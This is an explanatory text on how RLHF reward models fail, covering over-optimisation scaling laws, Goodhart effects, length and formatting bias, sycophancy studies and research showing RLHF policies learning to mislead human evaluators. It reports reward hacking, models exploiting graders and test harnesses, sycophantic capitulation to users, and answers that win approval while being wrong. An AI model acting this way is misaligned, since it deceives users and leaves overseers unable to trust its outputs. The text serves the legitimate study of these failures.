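*Llama 2* shows how much a reward model's agreement with human raters depends on the difficulty of the choice. Meta's raters recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, and the table gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model picked the same answer.

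| Strength of preference | Safety model on safety comparisons | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The models did little better than chance on the closest choices. Meta also used these ratings in training by requiring a wider gap in scores when the rater's preference was strong. If the required margin is one point, a gap of one point has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly.

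To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most InstructGPT comparisons. A single judgment doesn't show whether other raters would have agreed, or whether the prompt divides people by background or belief. Ouyang and colleagues note that following the average rater may be wrong for text that mainly affects a minority. They describe their models as trained to the preferences of a particular group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia working under OpenAI's instructions.

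Telling raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty may also have had an unintended effect. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model learned to do the same.

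### Claims that raters could not check

WebGPT quoted its sources so that raters could check whether a passage supported a claim, which is far easier than judging whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues still found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They also warned that this kind of training rewards the policy for choosing quotations that raters find convincing, even when those quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Citations also make wrong answers look more authoritative to users.

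Anthropic's raters had no such quotations. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the confident explanation. This may partly reflect the modelling gap, because the reward model had been trained only on replies written by models.

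The policy's own answers raised the same difficulty. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the policy gave a fluent history with small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not penalise errors that are subtle enough, and they doubt that it is the best way to train a model to be honest. Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that raters no longer depend on quotations chosen by the system they are judging.

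## Measuring over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues showed that summaries get worse when training pushes the reward model's score too far, but people had to read new summaries for every point on their curve. This took so much human labour that they couldn't measure how the damage depends on the size of the reward model or the number of comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues avoided the labour by replacing human raters with a large reward model and treating its scores as the true reward.

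Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that an over-optimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model, even on held-out data. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model therefore does not reveal the problem, and researchers need a second measure of quality.

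### A reward model in place of raters

The second measure, the *gold* reward model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate answers written by people. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

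The proxy score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Simple curves fitted the gold scores well when the team measured distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ bends it down sooner. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods.

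The team chose these formulas by trying several shapes and keeping those that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly strict test. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

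### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has a slope of $\alpha-2\beta d$. It peaks where the slope is zero:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The best-of-n curve falls back to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve does so at 2.7 times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the divergence.

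The table works through an example. The coefficients are invented: $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.45$ and $\beta=0.15$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 150 | **0.80** | 0.69 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.97 |
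| 55 | out of reach | – | **1.11** |
| 400 | out of reach | – | 0.01 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats in this example. At 9 nats it is over-optimised, although its answers are still better than the starting policy's.

Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the best-of-n peak and moves it to four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning peak is much more sensitive to $\beta$, which appears in an exponent. Raising $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 nats to 20. A developer would have to know $\beta$ quite precisely to use the formula to decide when to stop training.

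### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by score, and let $u$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores lower than a given one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

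$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that the n answers are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula in general gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is so improbable that duplicates are rare, which is usually true of long answers but often not of one-word answers.

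As in the summary experiments, reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, about ten times as much on Lambert's reading of the curves. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting policy already gives. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of the resulting changes to the policy may have nothing to do with the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

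### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data lowered the loss much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and the team offered no formula for the relationship with data.

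When the team compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. The similarity is unexpected, since a larger policy might find more of a reward model's weaknesses or find them sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

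The KL penalty worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given divergence from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score the same as an unpenalised policy's. On this evidence, a developer who can measure true reward during training could drop the penalty and stop when that reward peaks, with no loss in true reward. Most developers can't measure it, and without a penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy ended up repeating the same few words. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

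### Retraining in rounds

Anthropic and Meta collected fresh comparisons and retrained their reward models in rounds. The fitted curve gives a rough prediction of how much this helps. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers $d/k$, so the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

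Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\ln k$. With the invented coefficients above, a policy at 55 nats gains 1.11 in one round and 2.65 over four rounds.

The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, even though the answers improve and become harder to tell apart. It also assumes that distances add up, so that two rounds of distance 2 leave the policy at distance 4. Under these assumptions, $k$ rounds make the best achievable reward $k$ times as high, which can't continue forever. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become short enough, but they didn't test how short that is. The formula also implies that retraining leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so any loss of reward reflected in this term would remain.

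### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four effects, and Gao and colleagues used this scheme to interpret their coefficients.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are on average less good than their height suggests. Suppose an answer's score is its quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The average quality of answers with score $s$ is then

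$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of quality, the fraction is 2/3. Answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2, and answers that score 6 have an average quality of 4. Average quality is lower than the score but keeps rising with it. Noise of this kind can't produce a peak, so the fall in gold reward must have another cause.

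In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs for which the earlier relationship between the reward model's score and true quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will go on rewarding length after it stops adding anything. Gao and colleagues think this effect causes most of the decline, which would make $\beta$ a measure of it. They connect regressional Goodhart with $\alpha$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, as one would expect if they extrapolate better, but no experiment separated the extremal and regressional effects.

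*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The team expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in its data.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models, which were versions of GPT-3, too weak to do this and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for stronger ones. Lambert describes newer models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task, so the curves may not predict their behaviour well.

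### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Fitted curves describe how particular reward models behaved. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any imperfect proxy could be "unhackable", meaning that a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

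Even the first proxy fails once the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of only 0.5 but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

The general proof relies on the same freedom. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, their weights point in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. This holds even among policies that are close to the best by the proxy, because small changes are still possible among them. A language model samples its words at random, so it has this freedom too.

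It follows that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. But under this definition, a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is arguably too strict. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in theory miss a way to solve climate change, but its training was never likely to find one. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

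*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is a more practical threshold. In the invented best-of-n example, the answers at 9 nats are worse than those at 4 nats but still better than the starting policy's. They become worse than the starting policy's only after 16 nats.

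### Rare answers with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, whereas in a *light-tailed* one, such as the normal distribution, it shrinks at least exponentially.

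Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but gives an answer scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t$. Those answers raise the average score by about 1 or more, since they contribute at least $t\times 1/t$. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for two made-up reference models. In the heavy-tailed one, answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and in the light-tailed one, they do so with probability $e^{-t}$.

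| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

If the distribution of reward scores has a heavy tail, answers with extreme scores are not that rare under the reference model. A policy that favours answers scoring above some threshold can then achieve the same gain in average score with less and less divergence as the threshold rises. It can therefore reach any average score while staying as close to the reference model as the developer requires. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the answers are on average no better than before.

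When the errors have a light tail, a bound on the divergence also bounds the score. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached a related result by a different argument in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In their analysis, whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error.

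The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both the reward and the divergence grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 sequences from a chat model. They then searched for strings of tokens that this reward model overrates. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in score. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

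If errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, the gold reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors do depend on quality, because the features that a reward model overrates tend to make answers worse. Errors can do harm even if they don't favour bad answers on average. If a reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones, the highest scores go mostly to middling answers that it happens to overrate, and stronger selection stops finding the very good ones. Tail measurements alone therefore can't show that a reward model is safe to optimise, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked.

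### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provided the missing formula for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They studied how far a policy should move from its reference model when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(K,\ln M)}$, where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence.

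They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of these answers relevant. They prove that no policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

over a reference policy that ignores reward. The proof consists of two separate limits.

The first applies even to a policy that knows every true reward. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the whole curve raises the average with the least KL divergence. A shift of $s$ produces a divergence of $s^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where the gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

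The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gives only an average reward. The policy can therefore do little better than choose the best of about $2pM$ answers. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

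If $p$ is one in a thousand, for example, the second limit is $2.9\sigma$ with 30,000 comparisons, $3.6\sigma$ with 300,000, and $4.2\sigma$ with 3 million. Each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by less than the one before and justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair among them, and have the policy favour the winners. The result also holds if raters make random mistakes, though the constant then depends on how noisy the labels are.

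This theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof gives each answer the average true reward that the comparisons imply, which is the best possible use of the data. A policy trained on such a proxy stops improving once it has used all the information in the comparisons, but extra optimisation doesn't make it worse. Real reward models give confident scores even to answers the data contain no information about, and optimisation can push a policy towards those answers.

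A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers to each prompt. Besides best-of-n, they used *tilting*, which weights each sampled answer by an exponential function of its proxy score. Tilting approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, and the form of that policy follows from the derivation for the summary experiments. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of optimisation and fitted four functions of $M$ to these peaks.

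The table gives the share of variation that each function explains in four of the ten settings. Random errors reversed about a third of the "noisy" labels.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
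| 4B, exact, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root. The evidence favouring the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker. Both fit the smallest proxy about equally well, and the plain logarithm fits marginally better with noisy labels. The difference was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The fits of 97 to 99% in the paper's abstract also apply only to exact labels.

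The experiments don't yet show that the law holds for RLHF as companies practise it. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, so their results don't show whether more comparisons per prompt would help as much. The formula fitted their gold scores even though the scores weren't normally distributed. They note that direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, produces a similar rise and fall.

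### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model has no judgement gap, because its scores are the true reward by definition, whereas human labellers can get tired, misread an answer or mistake confidence for accuracy. Gao and colleagues name the absence of this gap as the main limitation of their work, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Their curves measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller. If people had supplied the labels, the real quality of the answers could have started to fall while the labellers' approval was still rising.

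One of their own examples shows the difference. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to pick the best of n answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. Its gold score of 0.55 was the highest of the three, although most people would say the answer is a sponge.

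The gold model and the proxies in that work were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared weaknesses that don't show up in the gap between their scores. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families. They also used noisy labels, which brought the experiment closer to human rating, but the added mistakes were random and didn't include the kind that most raters share.

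## What models learn to exploit in raters and reward models

Most raters tend to favour answers that are long, agree with the user or sound confident. A reward model can turn a slight preference for these traits into a consistent rule, and the policy then trains on that rule.

If raters shown an exploit beside a better answer would choose the better answer, the exploit comes from the modelling gap. A more accurate reward model can fix only exploits of this kind. Most of the cases that researchers have measured also involve the judgement gap.

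### Length

Longer summaries accounted for about a third of the human-feedback policy's advantage in the 2020 experiments. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward model's score came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. In the WebGPT set, people chose the better answer. In a set from the technical forum Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes counted as better. In the synthetic dialogue set, a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately bad one, for example after being instructed to be unhelpful.

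To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher scores, the study sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Suppose that short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and that training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 0.6, but answers of the same length score no better than before, so length explains the whole gain.

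| Comparisons | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Rise in score | Share of the rise not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| Synthetic dialogue | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. A run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%, which is probably the better estimate. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the maximum length when training began, so the policy had little to gain by writing more.

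Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone:

$$R=1-\left|\frac{\ell}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 0.64, a 156-token answer scores 1, and a 230-token answer scores 0.53. A panel of language models, used in place of human raters, then compared each trained policy with the starting policy.

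| How the answers were produced | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Synthetic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A judge's preference for long answers can't explain all of this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost to the starting policy, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 and won. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to lengthen them by describing more. Training on length can therefore produce better answers, so a policy's win over its starting point is weak evidence that the reward model has learned anything subtle.

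The comparisons themselves favoured length only slightly, since a rule that always picked the longer answer did a little better than chance in all three sets. The reward models favoured length much more strongly, and on WebGPT the correlation between score and length was 0.72. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so that reward model had learned little apart from length. On the synthetic dialogue, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

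A better reward model can partly correct length bias. Augmenting the WebGPT training data, instead of balancing it, halved the correlation between length and reward to 0.35 and left accuracy at 62.5%. But people have this bias too. In the 2020 tests, they preferred the longer, worse summary about a quarter of the time. If raters take length as a sign of thoroughness, any reward model that predicts their ratings well will also score longer answers higher.

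The effect persists with recent models. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, trained two chat models against a fixed reward model. Training with the RLOO algorithm lengthened the answers of the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, by 43% and those of LLaMA3-8B by 15%. A language model then judged the answers, and the test reported both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. Qwen's raw win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.0%, while its adjusted win rate rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, so the adjustment removed more than a third of the apparent gain. Of the four standard algorithms they compared on Qwen, REINFORCE++ produced the longest answers and the highest raw win rate, but the lowest adjusted one.

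### Formatting and stock phrases

Huang and colleagues also name markdown formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences as patterns that policies exploit. Even a weak pattern in the comparisons can come to dominate a policy's writing.

Training against a reward model can turn a mild rater preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose that answers containing a certain phrase win 60% of comparisons against otherwise similar answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the reward model adds this amount to every answer with the phrase, whatever the prompt. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it multiplies the odds of using the phrase by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If 1% of the reference model's answers contain the phrase, about 37% of the best policy's answers do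 when β is 0.1, and about 97% when β is 0.05. Training may stop well short of that optimum, as it did in the 2019 experiments, but it still moves the policy toward it.

The over-trained summaries that ended in "pls halp" are an extreme result of the modelling gap, the difference between the reward model's scores and raters' judgments. A preference for headings and bullet points is harder to trace to one cause, because readers often find them useful. A reward model that gives points for bullets in a letter of condolence, where raters would mark them down, has overgeneralised. But if raters skim the answers and reward whichever looks tidier, a reward model that favours bullets has predicted their ratings correctly. Raters in 2019 took a similar shortcut when they favoured copied summaries, which were quick to check.

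### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* means seeking people's approval in ways that developers don't want, most often by telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested.

The assistants commented more positively on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were really not sure, could lower accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also repeated users' errors. One assistant could identify John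 Donne as the author of "Song", but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user said it was hers.

All five assistants had trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked at what the comparisons reward. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's stated views. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those features:

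$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters value the feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a sum of readable features in place of a neural network's score. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been trained on, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

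Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. By the arithmetic used for the stock phrase, a bonus of 0.24 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 11 when β is 0.1. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, so the danger is greatest when the truth and the user's opinion conflict.

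Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. They used the reward model that had trained Claude 2 to score three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a persuasive endorsement of the misconception. The endorsement scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

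The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, so some of the difference may come from the preference for more detailed answers. The endorsements were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

Human raters made similar mistakes. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the reply that corrected the misconception and explained why over the one that endorsed it, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of the workers was the user who held the false belief, so they had no opinion to defend, but they couldn't always tell which reply was right.

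Sycophancy therefore involves both the reward model's errors in predicting raters and the raters' own errors. A reward model that predicted raters better would reward the truth on easy misconceptions, where raters recognise it, but would learn their errors on hard ones. The network may already contain some of the information it needs to favour truthful replies. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies.

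Evidence is mixed on whether optimising against human preferences makes sycophancy worse. With best-of-n sampling, stronger selection by the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured: deferring to a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, which may explain their opposite results for repeated mistakes. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and imitation had probably contributed to it. But reinforcement learning didn't remove it, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy.

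In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues looked at more stages of training. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, starting with base models that had only learned to predict text, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The base models largely lacked the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects, but every version with further training had it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

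That result rules out internet text as the main source of this habit, but it doesn't show that human comparisons are the source. Further training also includes imitating example conversations, and examples in which the assistant politely gives way could teach the same behaviour.

All these studies count behaviours, but the same behaviour can have different causes. An assistant that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user or treating the objection as evidence. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that the studies it covered don't evaluate how people perceive the answers.

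### Errors that look right

Sycophantic replies exploit what the user already believes. When the rater has no opinion on a subject, a policy can still win approval for a wrong answer that is hard to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with about 150 hours of human evaluation.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the arguments, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and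 didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

The researchers used PPO with three different rewards. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

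| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so the policies' accuracy doesn't affect it. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

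The evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained policy's answers. They used the full three minutes on passages from both policies, and they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests on the trained policy's programs. A few gullible people can't account for the result, because between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained policy's answers.

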